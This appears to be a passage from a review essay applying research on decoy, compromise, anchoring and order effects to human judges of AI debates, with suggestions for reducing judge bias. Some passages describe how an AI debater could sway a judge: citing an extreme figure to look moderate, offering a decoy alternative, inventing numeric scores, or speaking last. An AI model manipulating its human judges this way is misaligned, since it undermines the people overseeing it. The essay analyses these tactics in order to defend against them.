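The compromise effect was large in the main experiment, but accountability did not clearly strengthen it. Brands gained an average of 17.5 percentage points from being in the middle. For example, 26 per cent chose a calculator with 16 functions and a 3 per cent chance of needing repair when it was at one end of the range, and 48 per cent when it was in the middle. Accountability added only 2.6 points to the average gain, which could easily be chance. Simonson points out that students at two of the universities took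 the prospect of justifying themselves less seriously, and that accountability did strengthen the effect at his own university. That could be why, but a result in one subgroup is weak evidence when the full sample shows no clear effect.

A further experiment suggests a reason for the difference. Simonson asked 100 psychology students to predict how a class would react to each choice. They expected both dominating and middle options to attract less criticism, but only dominating options to be easier to justify, perhaps because a middle option isn't the best at anything. When asked whom they would criticise more, 65 chose a student who tends to avoid the middle option and 35 chose one who tends to pick it, whom some called "wishy washy". So a judge who mainly fears blame has a reason to take the middle position, but one who has to write a convincing argument may not.

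Simonson also recorded 21 graduate students thinking aloud while they chose. One had rated a supermarket's distance 10 out of 10 for importance and its variety only 4. This student first picked the nearest shop, then switched to the one with the most variety after noticing that it was both closer and better stocked than a third shop. The students talked longer, and mentioned difficulty more often, when they chose a dominating option without starting from the attribute they cared about most. They also took longer when they chose the middle option. These results count against the idea that people use decoys as a shortcut to save effort, so telling judges to think harder may not protect them from these effects.

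### Retests of the accountability result

The claim that accountability strengthens the attraction effect has been tested at least twice more. *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect* (Connolly, Reb and Kausel, 2013) reports that Slaughter, Bagger and Li (2006) asked people to choose a salesperson for a shop and found an attraction effect only when participants expected to be accountable.

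Connolly and colleagues ran their own test with 242 business students. Some chose a job for themselves, and others chose a plant manager for a company. Every student saw two serious options and a decoy. The researchers varied which option the decoy favoured, so about half the students should have chosen the favoured option if the decoy had no effect. One group learned beforehand that a graduate student would evaluate their essays on how they had decided, and that some of them would be interviewed. Another group read a reminder that they might later regret their choice.

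| Group | Chose the option the decoy favoured |
|---|---|
| No special instructions | 68% |
| Accountable | 76% |
| Reminded of regret | 41% |

The difference between the accountable group and the group without instructions was not significant, and it came entirely from the choice of a manager, where the favoured option's share rose from 66 to 83 per cent. In the choice of a job, the share stayed at about 70 per cent.

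The later experiment is a weak replication, but it isn't much evidence against Simonson either. On the same measure, averaged over his four brands, about 70 per cent of accountable students and 59 per cent of the others chose the dominating option. That gap of about 11 points is close to the eight points in the later experiment. An experiment would need roughly 350 people in each group to detect a ten-point gap reliably, and the later one had about 80.

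The accountability may also have been too mild, since only 49 per cent of the accountable students said they had expected to explain themselves. Of those who had expected to, 95 per cent chose the favoured option, but they may have differed from the other students in other ways.

The essays fit Simonson's explanation. Among accountable students, 38 per cent pointed out that the decoy was worse than another option, against 15 per cent of those without instructions. Across the whole experiment, 53 students pointed this out, and 52 of them chose the better option. But they wrote the essays after choosing, so some may have thought of the argument only afterwards.

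Connolly and colleagues think the effect of accountability may have been weak because it combined two things with opposite effects, being evaluated by others and having to give reasons. They cite Simonson and Nowlis (2000), who found that people with a strong need to be unique gave unconventional reasons and made unconventional choices when they explained their choices. Such a person may avoid the middle or dominating option because everyone else would take it. That protects her from a decoy, but she hasn't weighed the options any better. If a laboratory hires some judges who avoid these options and others who are drawn to them, the average verdict could look unaffected by a decoy even though the decoy has changed many individual verdicts.

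The reminder about regret worked much better in this experiment, possibly because it made students justify the choice to themselves. These students reported trying harder than the group without instructions and rarely used the argument about the decoy. The reminder also worked when the choice would affect a company, which is closer to a debate judge's position than choosing one's own job.

It may not be a general remedy, though. Connolly and Reb report in *Regret aversion in reason-based choice* that its effect varies from one justification-based bias to another. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry on *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, lists one attempt by Xiao and colleagues (2020) to repeat the 2013 work and records the outcome as mixed.

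### Whether decoys work without numbers

Accountability can strengthen the attraction effect only where the effect occurs, and critics doubt that it occurs much outside experiments like Simonson's. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) compared ways of presenting the options across a long series of studies. The effect appeared in four of five cases where numbers alone described every attribute, in two of five where pictures or words accompanied the numbers, and in none of the 27 where people could taste, see or otherwise experience at least one attribute directly. Sometimes the decoy hurt the option it resembled. For instance, 53 per cent of people chose grape Kool-Aid over cherry, but only 39 per cent did when the choice also included a watery grape one.

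Some of these studies changed only the format. In one, 791 people chose between a 73 per cent chance of winning $12 and a 28 per cent chance of winning $33. The decoy was a 28 per cent chance of winning $30. When the researchers printed the chances as percentages, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21 to 37 per cent. When they drew the chances as shaded parts of a wheel, the share was 34 per cent without the decoy and 35 per cent with it.

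People understood the wheels, since a separate group estimated the chances almost exactly. However, the wheels alone made the $33 gamble nearly as popular as the decoy made it in the other version. A similar experiment with larger prizes showed the same pattern, so there may have been fewer undecided people whose choice the decoy could change.

Later work suggests that the attraction effect is real but weaker and more fragile than the early studies implied. Castillo replicated it with a more refined design, found a smaller effect than previous reports had, and concluded that no existing explanation fully accounts for it. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2022), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, point out that numbers can't be necessary for the effect, because animals show it without any numerals and people show a smaller version of it when judging the size of shapes. *Factors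 that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice* reports that a decoy is more likely to backfire when all the options score extremely highly on the better attribute of the option it is meant to favour.

Frederick and colleagues repeated an older experiment that described quality with both ratings and verbal descriptions, and found an attraction effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the ratings and kept the descriptions. This is the most relevant result for debate because most arguments about values use words, so decoys may do little there. These studies did not test the compromise effect, but it may weaken in the same way, since Simonson's evidence for it also comes from products described by numbers.

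### Decoys and false middles in a debate

None of these experiments used AI debates, but a debater could use both effects. Suppose Alice argues that a country should admit 50,000 immigrants a year and Bob argues for 150,000. Bob mentions that some campaigners want 500,000. He doesn't defend that figure, but it makes his own look moderate. Alice can reply that other campaigners want to admit nobody, which makes hers look moderate too. The effects may then cancel out, unless Bob makes his remark in the last speech, when Alice can't reply.

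Bob could use a decoy by saying that the country might also admit 150,000 people through a slower and more expensive procedure, and explaining why his own plan is better. Everything he says may be true. A judge who must write down her reasons can then easily write that Bob's plan was clearly better than an alternative. This sounds careful, but a reviewer who reads only her explanation might not notice that it leaves out Alice's plan. Reviewers could guard against this by asking why the winning position beat the other side's position, and ignoring comparisons with anything else.

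An AI debater can also easily turn a question of value into numbers, for example by scoring Alice's plan 4 for fairness and 8 for cost, and Bob's plan 8 and 5. If Frederick and colleagues are right, decoys work best in this format. A debate's rules could ban invented scores but allow real quantities, such as the price of concrete.

The middle position is sometimes right. A judge who is unsure how to weigh newcomers' interests against residents' may sensibly choose a moderate immigration level, because it limits how wrong she can be. But she makes a mistake if her choice depends on which extremes the debaters happened to mention, as it would if she chose 150,000 after hearing about 500,000 but 50,000 after hearing about zero.

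### The limits of a two-way choice

Letting the judge choose only between two answers stops her from voting for a decoy or splitting the difference, but it may not remove the compromise effect. Simonson tested a version of this by describing a third option and telling students that it was unavailable, and the effect remained. Half of the students chose an apartment six miles away in fair condition over one 11 miles away in better condition when only those two were listed. When the list also included a shabbier apartment one mile away that nobody could rent, 66 per cent chose the one six miles away.

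Students also chose between a calculator battery that lasted 12 hours with a 2 per cent chance of corrosion and one that lasted 14 hours with a 4 per cent chance. They also saw a third battery that was unavailable. When it lasted 10 hours, 66 per cent chose the 12-hour battery, and when it lasted 16 hours, 40 per cent did. Accountability did not change this shift. Bob's mention of 500,000 immigrants works in the same way, since the judge can't vote for that figure but still hears it.

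If the debate's organisers forbade any mention of a third position, honest debaters would sometimes be unable to make their case. Someone arguing against a flood wall, for example, may have to explain that moving the houses would protect people for less money. A strict two-way choice can also leave out the best answer, and it lets whoever picks the two positions decide what the judge may conclude.

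If there are more than two serious positions, a laboratory could hold a separate debate for each pair and give each debate to a different judge, so that no judge hears the whole list. Three positions need three debates, but ten need 45. The results may also be circular, with the first position beating the second, the second beating the third and the third beating the first, in which case the laboratory would need another rule to pick a winner.

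A laboratory can test for the problem more easily by taking a finished debate, adding or removing a passage that mentions a third position, and checking whether the verdict between the original two changes. The test doesn't need an answer key, but the passage must give the judge no new reason to prefer either side. To find out whether accountability makes decoys more effective in debates, the laboratory could compare judges who must justify their verdicts with judges who need not, collecting several hundred verdicts from each group.

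## Considering the opposite

Accountable judges think harder, but they may spend the extra effort on irrelevant details or on finding a defensible excuse. Considering the opposite instead has a judge think specifically about how the conclusion she is leaning against could be true.

### Telling people what to do instead of what to be

In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each group thought the study that supported its view was better done. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) compared two instructions for preventing this bias.

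Researchers told some people to be as fair and unbiased as possible when rating studies. They told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given a study the same rating if its results had supported the other side of the issue. The second instruction reduced bias more.

Their second experiment made the same comparison for a different bias. People trying to find out whether a stranger is an extravert tend to choose questions that would make almost anyone sound like one, such as what he would do to liven up a party. Considering the opposite again worked better than trying to be fair. Lord and colleagues prompted people to do it with an explicit instruction or with materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

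People were probably not just giving the researchers what they wanted. If they had been, the instruction to be unbiased should have had the larger effect, because it makes the researchers' hopes much more obvious than a question about a study's results does. The samples were fairly small, though, as Lord and colleagues had 150 participants across the two experiments, with at most a few dozen for each instruction.

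The goal probably worked less well than the procedure because people often think they are already being fair. Someone who dislikes a study's conclusion may find real flaws in it, such as a comparison of neighbouring states that differ in other ways. Telling her to be fair gives her nothing new to do, but asking whether she would have minded the same flaw in a study she agreed with gives her something to check. *Aiding Lay Decision Making Using a Cognitive Competencies Approach* cites a similar point by Larrick, that greater involvement in a task helps only people who already know the best strategy for it. Lerner and Tetlock likewise conclude that accountability can't teach people a rule they never learned.

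### How a starting idea brings its own evidence

Experiments on anchoring suggest a more specific explanation. An anchor is a number someone considers before making an estimate, and it pulls the estimate towards itself. In Tversky and Kahneman's best-known example (1974), people first said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below a number they thought a wheel of fortune had picked. The average estimate was 45 per cent among people given 65 and 25 per cent among those given 10.

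Anchoring is very hard to correct. Wilson and colleagues (1996) found that neither offering a prize for the best estimate nor warning people about the bias and its direction reduced anchoring.

*Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) explains anchoring by selective accessibility, meaning that a starting idea brings to mind the facts that fit it. For example, asking someone whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks would bring to mind facts that fit that price.

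1. To answer, a person tests the possibility that the price is 40,000 marks.
2. She does this by looking for facts that would fit, such as that a Mercedes or a BMW costs even more.
3. Those facts are then the easiest ones to remember.
4. When she has to give her own figure, she relies on whatever comes to mind easily, so the figure is too close to 40,000.

If this is right, a prize doesn't help because she is still working from a biased set of facts, however hard she tries. A warning doesn't help much either, because she would have to guess how far the anchor had moved her. Looking for reasons why the anchor is wrong should help, since it brings the missing facts to mind.

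Mussweiler and colleagues tested this on 60 car mechanics and dealers, all with more than five years' experience. A man drove up in a ten-year-old Opel Kadett, said that his girlfriend had dented it, and asked whether it was worth repairing. He mentioned that he thought the car should sell for about 2,800 marks, or to other experts about 5,000. An independent expert had estimated that a dealer would buy it for 3,300 and sell it for 4,500. Half of the mechanics and dealers then heard that a friend had called the man's price too high (or too low), and he asked, "What would you say argues against this price?" Finally, everyone estimated the car's value. These are the average estimates in marks:

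| Price the customer suggested | No arguments requested | Arguments against the price requested |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3,563 | 3,130 |
| 2,800 | 2,520 | 2,783 |

The customer's suggestion changed the estimate by 1,043 marks when he asked for no arguments and by 347 when he did. Asking for arguments removed about two thirds of the effect, although each group had only 15 people and the reduction was only modestly significant. The participants were experts with the car in front of them, so the result is more relevant to professional judges than most laboratory findings are.

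Politeness could explain part of the effect. A mechanic may not want to tell a customer that his car is worth much less than he thinks, and being asked for arguments gives the mechanic permission to say so. But politeness wouldn't stop a mechanic from giving a price above a customer's low suggestion, and asking for arguments raised those estimates too.

A second experiment addressed politeness more directly by telling 31 students that the anchors had been chosen at random. The students estimated, for example, how likely Chancellor Kohl was to win the next German election, after considering either 20 or 80 per cent. Some first listed three arguments that he would win, and others listed three arguments that he would lose. Students who argued that an outcome would happen gave estimates almost one standard deviation higher than those who argued that it would not.

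These arguments moved students' estimates in the direction argued for, whichever anchor they had seen, and the gap between the estimates for the two anchors did not change significantly. Listing arguments therefore shifts estimates without removing the anchoring effect, and it offsets the anchor only if the arguments point the other way. Mussweiler and colleagues concede that correcting for an influence that doesn't exist can make an accurate judgment worse.

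A laboratory that assumes primacy might tell debate judges to look for faults in the first speaker's case, which would increase the bias of a judge who favours the last speaker. Asking judges to argue against whichever answer they currently favour avoids this, because nobody has to know which order effect each judge has.

A more recent test found weaker effects. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people rated a company's supplier after seeing a high anchor. Considering the opposite lowered their rating of its costs from 6.21 to 5.75 but changed their rating of its service little, from 5.30 to 5.09. It also made them less likely to want to use the supplier again (68 per cent against 74). The differences in cost rating and willingness to use the supplier again were significant, but they were about a third of a standard deviation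 and would narrowly miss the usual threshold on a two-sided test.

### One reason against the chosen answer

Overconfidence seems to have a similar cause. People are well calibrated if, for example, 80 per cent of the answers they give with 80 per cent confidence are right. In earlier studies, people were right on only about 75 per cent of the answers they gave with 90 per cent confidence, and were wrong about 20 per cent of the time when they said they were certain.

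Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, asked 73 volunteers general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. The volunteers answered ten questions normally. For another ten, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each answer, and rated how strong each reason was. They were much better calibrated on these questions, and the remaining overconfidence was mostly in answers they gave with at least 90 per cent confidence.

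This shows that writing reasons helps, but not which reasons matter. In a second experiment, 200 people chose an answer and then wrote the best reason for it, the best reason against it, or one of each. Only the reason against produced a significant improvement. Writing a supporting reason did not significantly help, presumably because people think of one anyway. This supports the idea that overconfidence comes partly from neglecting evidence against one's answer, as does the first experiment's finding that confidence depended on the amount and strength of the evidence for the chosen answer.

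Asking people for one reason on each side had little effect, although it should have worked as well as asking only for an opposing reason, since giving a supporting reason does no harm. Koriat and colleagues read the reasons and found that the opposing one often just qualified the supporting one. Asked whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, someone who chose Rome might write that "Sabines" sounds Latin, and then that she isn't sure it does. The second reason casts doubt on the first but is not evidence for India. Many forms for judges ask for the best point on each side, much like the request for both reasons.

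Eleven of the 66 people who had to give a reason against their answer wrote only or mostly reasons for it. The result remained significant with these people included. A laboratory should still check what its judges write, because about one in six may not follow the instruction.

These volunteers had already chosen an answer when they wrote the reason against it. Tetlock's students, who expected to defend their positions to somebody, thought in less complex ways after committing to them. It is unclear how a debate judge would respond if she had to write a reason against her vote after casting it and also expected a reviewer to question her. Having her write the reason before she votes would be safer.

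### Any plausible alternative

The opposite of a conclusion isn't always obvious. If a judge thinks a country should admit 50,000 immigrants a year, the opposite could be admitting 150,000, admitting none, or letting someone else decide the number.

Hirt and Markman (1995) found that considering an alternative outcome can reduce bias even if it isn't the opposite of the outcome people first explained. People asked to explain how an event might turn out in one particular way normally come to think that outcome more likely. This bias was smaller in people asked to explain two different outcomes, unless they found the second implausible. Hirt and Markman's explanation is that considering one plausible alternative leads people to think of others.

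A judge in a two-sided debate could therefore consider how the other debater's answer might be right, and would not need to look for a third answer, which might bring back the compromise effect. Plausibility is a bigger problem, because a strong debater can make the other side's answer seem absurd. Considering an answer that seems absurd will probably do little, yet this is when an honest debater who argued badly most needs the help.

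*How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes two possible reasons why considering alternatives works. People with two possibilities in mind may split the difference, or they may feel more uncertain and choose a middle answer to show it. Either would make an extreme estimate more moderate without improving anyone's understanding of the question.

### Why asking for more reasons can backfire

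Considering one reason against a conclusion can help, but considering ten made hindsight bias worse in the experiments Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) reported in *When Debiasing Backfires*. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think, after learning how something turned out, that it was always likely to turn out that way.

In their second experiment, 79 students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some were told who had won, half of them that it was the British and half that it was the Gurkhas. These students then estimated how likely they would have thought that outcome if nobody had told them. Before estimating, some listed two ways the other side could have won, and others tried to list ten.

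| What the students did | Average probability of the reported outcome |
|---|---|
| Did not learn who won | 48% |
| Learned who won, listed nothing | 58% |
| Learned who won, asked for two ways the other side could have won | 54% |
| Learned who won, asked for ten ways the other side could have won | 68% |

Knowing the result raised the estimate by about 10 points, and trying to think of ten alternatives doubled the increase to 20. The students asked for ten thought of about nine on average, so they had far more material against the outcome than the students who listed two.

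Sanna and colleagues think that people treat how hard it is to find reasons as evidence. A student who struggles to think of a tenth way the Gurkhas could have won would conclude that there weren't many ways. Students asked for ten ways found the task harder than those asked for two (median difficulty 6 versus 3 on a seven-point scale), and the harder a student found it, the more likely she thought the reported outcome was.

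Later experiments support this explanation. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people listed 4 or 12 ways in which a college football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have turned out differently. Twelve made the bias worse, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge. For them the trend went the other way. In *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias*, contracting the brow muscles while thinking about alternatives also made the known outcome seem more likely, as if the feeling of effort were enough. (Research on facial movements has a patchy record of replication, so the brow result deserves less weight than the others.)

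The benefit of listing two was less clear than the harm of listing ten. Students who listed two didn't differ significantly from those who listed none, and each group had only about 20 students.

### How many reasons to ask for

Each extra reason gives a judge more material against her view, but if reasons become hard to find, the difficulty may convince her that she was right, so she should stop before then. In these experiments, one reason against an answer improved calibration, three arguments moved estimates about the German election, and ten or twelve backfired. None of the experiments tested five to nine. When the customer asked for arguments without naming a number, the mechanics and dealers gave an average of 1.3 against the low price and 2.7 against the high one.

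It therefore seems sensible to ask for one reason, or at most two or three. It may be better still to name no number, since people can't fall short of a target they don't have. In their first experiment, Koriat and colleagues asked people for every reason they could find, with about three minutes per question, and this improved calibration more than asking for one reason did. The instruction to a debate judge might be: "Write down the strongest reason why the answer you favour could be wrong. Add others if they come to mind easily."

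Difficulty in finding counterarguments is sometimes informative. The mechanics found fewer arguments against the low price, which was also closer to their average estimate of the car's value. If a judge can't find even one decent reason against an answer, that is some evidence for it, but failing to find ten is almost no evidence, because few answers have ten good reasons against them.

A debate judge can also draw on the losing side's speeches, which should make it easier to find a reason for the opposite verdict. But using an argument someone else supplied is a different correction from having the judge think of one. Language models may not experience the difficulty of finding reasons as people do, although *Could you be wrong* (2025) proposes a similar prompt for them.

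### Which verdict the judge considers first

If considering an answer makes it seem more likely, the order in which people consider the possible answers should matter too. American judges in murder trials usually tell jurors to consider the possible verdicts from the harshest to the most lenient. In *Considering the Harshest Verdict First*, Greenberg, Williams and O'Brien (1986) had mock jurors consider the verdicts either in that order or starting with the lenient ones. In both experiments, those who started with the harshest verdict gave significantly harsher verdicts.

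They explain this by saying that people freeze on the first answer they come up with, as Kruglanski and Freund suggest, and look for evidence that confirms whatever they are testing. Selective accessibility predicts the same result. A juror who first asks whether the killing was first-degree murder thinks of the facts that suggest planning, and those facts are still in her mind when she considers manslaughter.

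This order effect comes from the order of the answers, not the order of the arguments, and someone running an AI debate could miss it. Suppose the question is "Should the city build a flood wall or move the houses?" and a coin toss decides which debater speaks first. The wall still comes first in the question every time, and perhaps on the form where the judge records her vote. If the answer she considers first has an advantage, the wall has it in every debate, and running more debates won't remove it. A separate coin toss for the order of the answers would, on average, balance the advantage between them.

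The finding also suggests a risk in asking judges to consider the opposite. A judge who considers her preferred answer, then the other one, and then votes has thought about the other one most recently. An experiment would be needed to tell whether that helps the other answer more than being first helps her preferred one.

### Order and framing effects

The experiments above tested considering the opposite on biased assimilation, the choice of questions about a stranger's personality, anchoring, overconfidence and hindsight bias. None of them tested whether it removes the effect of changing the order of two opposing arguments or describing the same options in two ways. Its use against order and framing effects therefore rests mostly on the idea that these effects have causes similar to those of the biases tested.

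Considering the opposite seems a reasonable way to correct for primacy, because a first impression seems to work much like an anchor and the judge can find the neglected evidence in the transcript. The case is weaker for recency, especially if the last speech has too much influence because it is the easiest to remember. A judge who favours the last speaker and looks for reasons against that side would still have to go back to the earlier speeches.

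Considering the opposite might shrink an order effect without changing the verdicts. Suppose a judge gives Alice's answer a probability of 0.65 when she speaks first and 0.45 when she speaks second. If considering the opposite only makes the judge less sure, it might move each probability a third of the way to 0.50, to 0.60 and about 0.47. The gap between the orders falls from 20 points to 13, but the judge still votes for Alice in one order and for Bob in the other, because moving a probability closer to 0.50 never takes it past 0.50.

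Considering the opposite changes votes only if it has more effect on a mistaken leaning than on a sound one. Limited evidence suggests that it does. The experts who heard the high price, which was further from their average estimate, changed their estimates by 433 marks when they had to argue against that price, while those who heard the low price changed theirs by 263. To find out whether the same happens in debates, a laboratory should record the judge's probability as well as her vote, with the arguments presented in both orders.

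The effect of considering the opposite on framing is harder to predict. Someone who prefers to save 200 of 600 people for certain, and has to argue against that choice, may realise that 400 people will die, which is the other wording of the problem. She might then change her mind or at least notice the conflict. But she may instead write that a one-in-three chance of saving everyone is worth taking, which stays within the original wording. Considering the opposite prompts her to look for another answer, but the framing effect comes from how the answers are described.

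Training has not clearly helped with framing either. In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) designed training to help people avoid ten biases, including framing, anchoring and overconfidence. The training taught general principles through analogies and did not have people consider the opposite. They tested 154 people, including an untrained control group, at the start and four weeks after the training. The training improved performance only on tasks that tested statistical principles, such as judging from small samples, and framing isn't one of these.

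## Counterarguments from the judge or from an opponent

A debate judge who is asked to consider the opposite has already read an argument for the other answer from the debater she is leaning against, probably a better one than she could make herself. If reading that argument helps her as much as thinking of one would, the debate already provides the correction.

But reading the other side can't be enough on its own. Everyone in the Bonn mock trials heard both sides' evidence, and its order still changed their estimates of guilt. Considering the opposite also reduced biased assimilation in people who already had the opposing study in front of them. In Liu and colleagues' debates about detective stories, judges read the whole debate and were still right more often when the true side spoke first. An opponent may remove part of the bias, and on some questions most of it, but the order effects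 in this research remained after people had heard both sides.

### Why a judge's own arguments might work better

In 1968 the psychologist Anthony Greenwald argued that a message persuades people through the thoughts they have in response to it. His evidence was that people's opinions matched their own recorded thoughts better than their memory of the message. If he was right, a debate speech persuades a judge only through what she thinks while reading it, and asking her to write a counterargument affects those thoughts directly.

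A judge who thinks of her own counterargument also starts from things she already believes. Suppose she favours the flood wall because she hates to see old neighbourhoods demolished. When she looks for a reason against the wall, she may realise that it would cut the neighbourhood off from its river. The debater who wants to move the houses doesn't know what she cares about and may spend the whole speech on the price of concrete. The judge is also unlikely to dismiss her own argument as a trick.

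How far people persuade themselves by arguing a side depends partly on whether they speak for a majority or a minority. *Devil's advocate or advocate of oneself* (2001) describes two studies in which people who argued against their own view persuaded themselves more when they spoke for a minority, while people who argued for their own view persuaded themselves more when they spoke for a majority. The number and kind of arguments they came up with did not differ. So a judge who writes the case for the side she rejects may change her mind more or less depending on how popular she thinks that side is, and a laboratory that lets her see other judges' votes adds an influence it can't easily measure.

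### Why an opponent's arguments might work better

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued in 2011 that human reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. They claimed that people are good at finding reasons for what they already think and at spotting faults in what others say, but bad at finding faults in their own opinions. If so, a judge would be bad at coming up with objections to her own view and much better at criticizing objections from someone else.

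The experiments of Koriat and colleagues fit this, since some people who had to write a reason against their answer wrote reasons for it instead. An opponent has no such reluctance. Supplied arguments should also avoid the backfiring that Sanna and colleagues found when people struggled to list ten objections, because reading ten objections takes little effort. (It may still dilute the good ones.)

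The judge also has to know something about the subject to think of an objection. One question in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or supported research into them and later lost interest. A judge who has never thought about supersonic aircraft has no facts to help her consider how her answer might be wrong. She can draw on her own opinions and experience if the question is whether a country should admit more immigrants. The judge's own counterarguments would therefore probably help most on questions of value and an opponent's on technical questions, with the flood wall somewhere in between. This is a guess from the two theories, and nobody seems to have tested it.

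Counterarguments from one source can also improve those from the other. *ArguMentor* (2024) tested a tool that shows people AI-written counter-perspectives. Human experts compared counterarguments that participants wrote with and without the tool, and agreed unanimously on 35 of 48 comparisons. In 71 per cent of those (about 25), they preferred the ones written with the tool. Participants also answered 78 per cent of reading questions in the style of an American college entrance test correctly with the tool, against 60 per cent without it. The better counterarguments may only have repeated what the tool said, though, and a person who writes a good counterargument may still not give it proper weight in a verdict.

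### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

Research on devil's advocates, people asked to argue against a group's view, comes closest to testing whether it matters where a counterargument comes from. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared devil's advocates with people who really disagreed, keeping the arguments identical. She describes both experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

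In the first, which she began in 1998, participants each believed they were discussing a personal injury case by computer with three other people. The group had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing from eight ranges, the highest of which was more than $525,000. Every participant preferred less than $150,000. The computer supplied the others' messages, and two of these people always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed as well, argued for a large sum because he believed in it, or made the same argument because the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case.

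Participants who had faced a sincere dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own, not counting paraphrases of the case or of other people's remarks, and their thoughts covered both sides. Participants who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting the position they already held, which resembles the defensive bolstering by Tetlock's students.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then asked whether it mattered what the devil's advocate personally thought. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and an accomplice of the experimenter typed objections from a script. There were four versions:

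- The accomplice simply disagreed.
- She played devil's advocate, and nobody knew her real opinion.
- She played devil's advocate, and everyone knew that she really agreed with the group.
- She played devil's advocate, and everyone knew that she believed what she was arguing.

Participants then listed as many solutions as they could. Only those who had faced plain disagreement came up with more solutions and more creative ones. The three kinds of devil's advocate did equally badly. The result for the last is surprising because she believed the same thing as the sincere dissenter, everyone knew she believed it, and she used the same words. She differed only in that the experimenter had asked her to play the part.

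Nemeth thinks people respond differently to someone playing a role because there is no point in trying to change an actor's mind, whereas a person who believes what she says and keeps saying it makes others consider that they may be wrong. A study by Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey is consistent with this. They put 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations into groups of three that either agreed from the start or contained a real disagreement, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to reduce the groups' bias towards information that supported their favourite option.

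Other research is more favorable to devil's advocates. Collins, in *Improving deliberation*, calls the findings mixed, with some evidence that appointing one improves a group's performance. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate took longer but based their plans on better assumptions than groups that used dialectical inquiry, in which the critic must also propose an alternative. AI debate is closer to dialectical inquiry, since each debater defends its own answer.

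### Are AI debaters devil's advocates?

In most debate experiments the researchers assign the sides, so a judge who knows this hears two devil's advocates. If she already favours the wall, she may discount the case for moving the houses because that debater would have argued for it regardless of the facts. Nemeth's first experiment suggests she might even become more confident in the wall. In the original proposal by Irving and colleagues, the debaters choose their own answers, which looks more sincere. But training still rewards them for winning, and a judge can't easily tell what an AI system believes.

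Debate also differs from Nemeth's experiments in ways that could help it. Her participants were trying to agree as a group, so they had a reason to care whether the dissenter could be won over, whereas a judge only has to decide who is right. Devil's advocates may also be ineffective partly because they don't try very hard. According to *Creating contrarian teams*, a book extract in Business Standard, a devil's advocate has little to gain by zealously challenging the dominant view. An AI debater has more reason to try, because it is rewarded only if it wins.

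Nemeth also measured the thoughts and solutions people produced, and neither of her experiments had a right answer. A judge with balanced thoughts may still give the wrong verdict. Her results are therefore a reason to check how much judges discount an assigned opponent, not a reason to expect debate to fail. A laboratory could collect two sets of debates on the same questions, one in which the systems picked their own answers and one in which it assigned the sides. It could then tell judges which kind they are reading and see whether they move less towards an assigned opponent. Some judges would have to read the same debates without the label, to separate its effect from that of the quality of the arguments.

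A judge could also play devil's advocate against her own view by writing the opposing case herself. Nemeth's two experiments didn't test this, and the studies of self-persuasion show only that the strength of the effect varies with whose side a person argues.

### Tests of supplied arguments

The first human tests of supplied counterarguments were discouraging. An earlier study had given people one argument for each of two answers to a hard reading question, with limited time to look at the passage, and found no gain in accuracy. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) added a counterargument to each side, and people were still no more accurate than those who saw no arguments. When people had little incentive to abstain from questions they were unsure about, the arguments made them slightly less accurate.

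In their first study, Recchia and colleagues had a language model supply the opposing case. They gave 192 people recruited online four two-choice questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person guessed, discussed the question with the model for as long as they liked, and then revised their answer. Half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. Everyone knew that the model was right most of the time. When asked directly, it was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

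People who read both arguments got 73 per cent of their final answers right, compared with 69 per cent for those who didn't. The planned tests showed no significant benefit, either in accuracy or in the probability people gave to the right answer. People also did no better than the model, since they would have got 75 per cent right by copying its answers.

The arguments made people less willing to follow the model. After talking to it, people who hadn't read them multiplied the odds they gave to its answer by about 5 on average, and people who had read them by about 3. When the model was wrong, the people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate, although the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. The same caution made their probabilities slightly worse overall, with an average Brier score of 0.376 against 0.329 (lower is better), because someone who trusts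 a model that is right three times in four will usually look well calibrated.

Recchia and colleagues also read the 72 conversations in which someone got the right answer although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20, the model had simply changed its answer. In 40, people had caught it contradicting itself or had combined what they learned by questioning it in different ways. Those 40 are closer to a judge finding her own objections. But nobody assigned people to ask good questions, and the researchers warn that a more capable system might not contradict itself.

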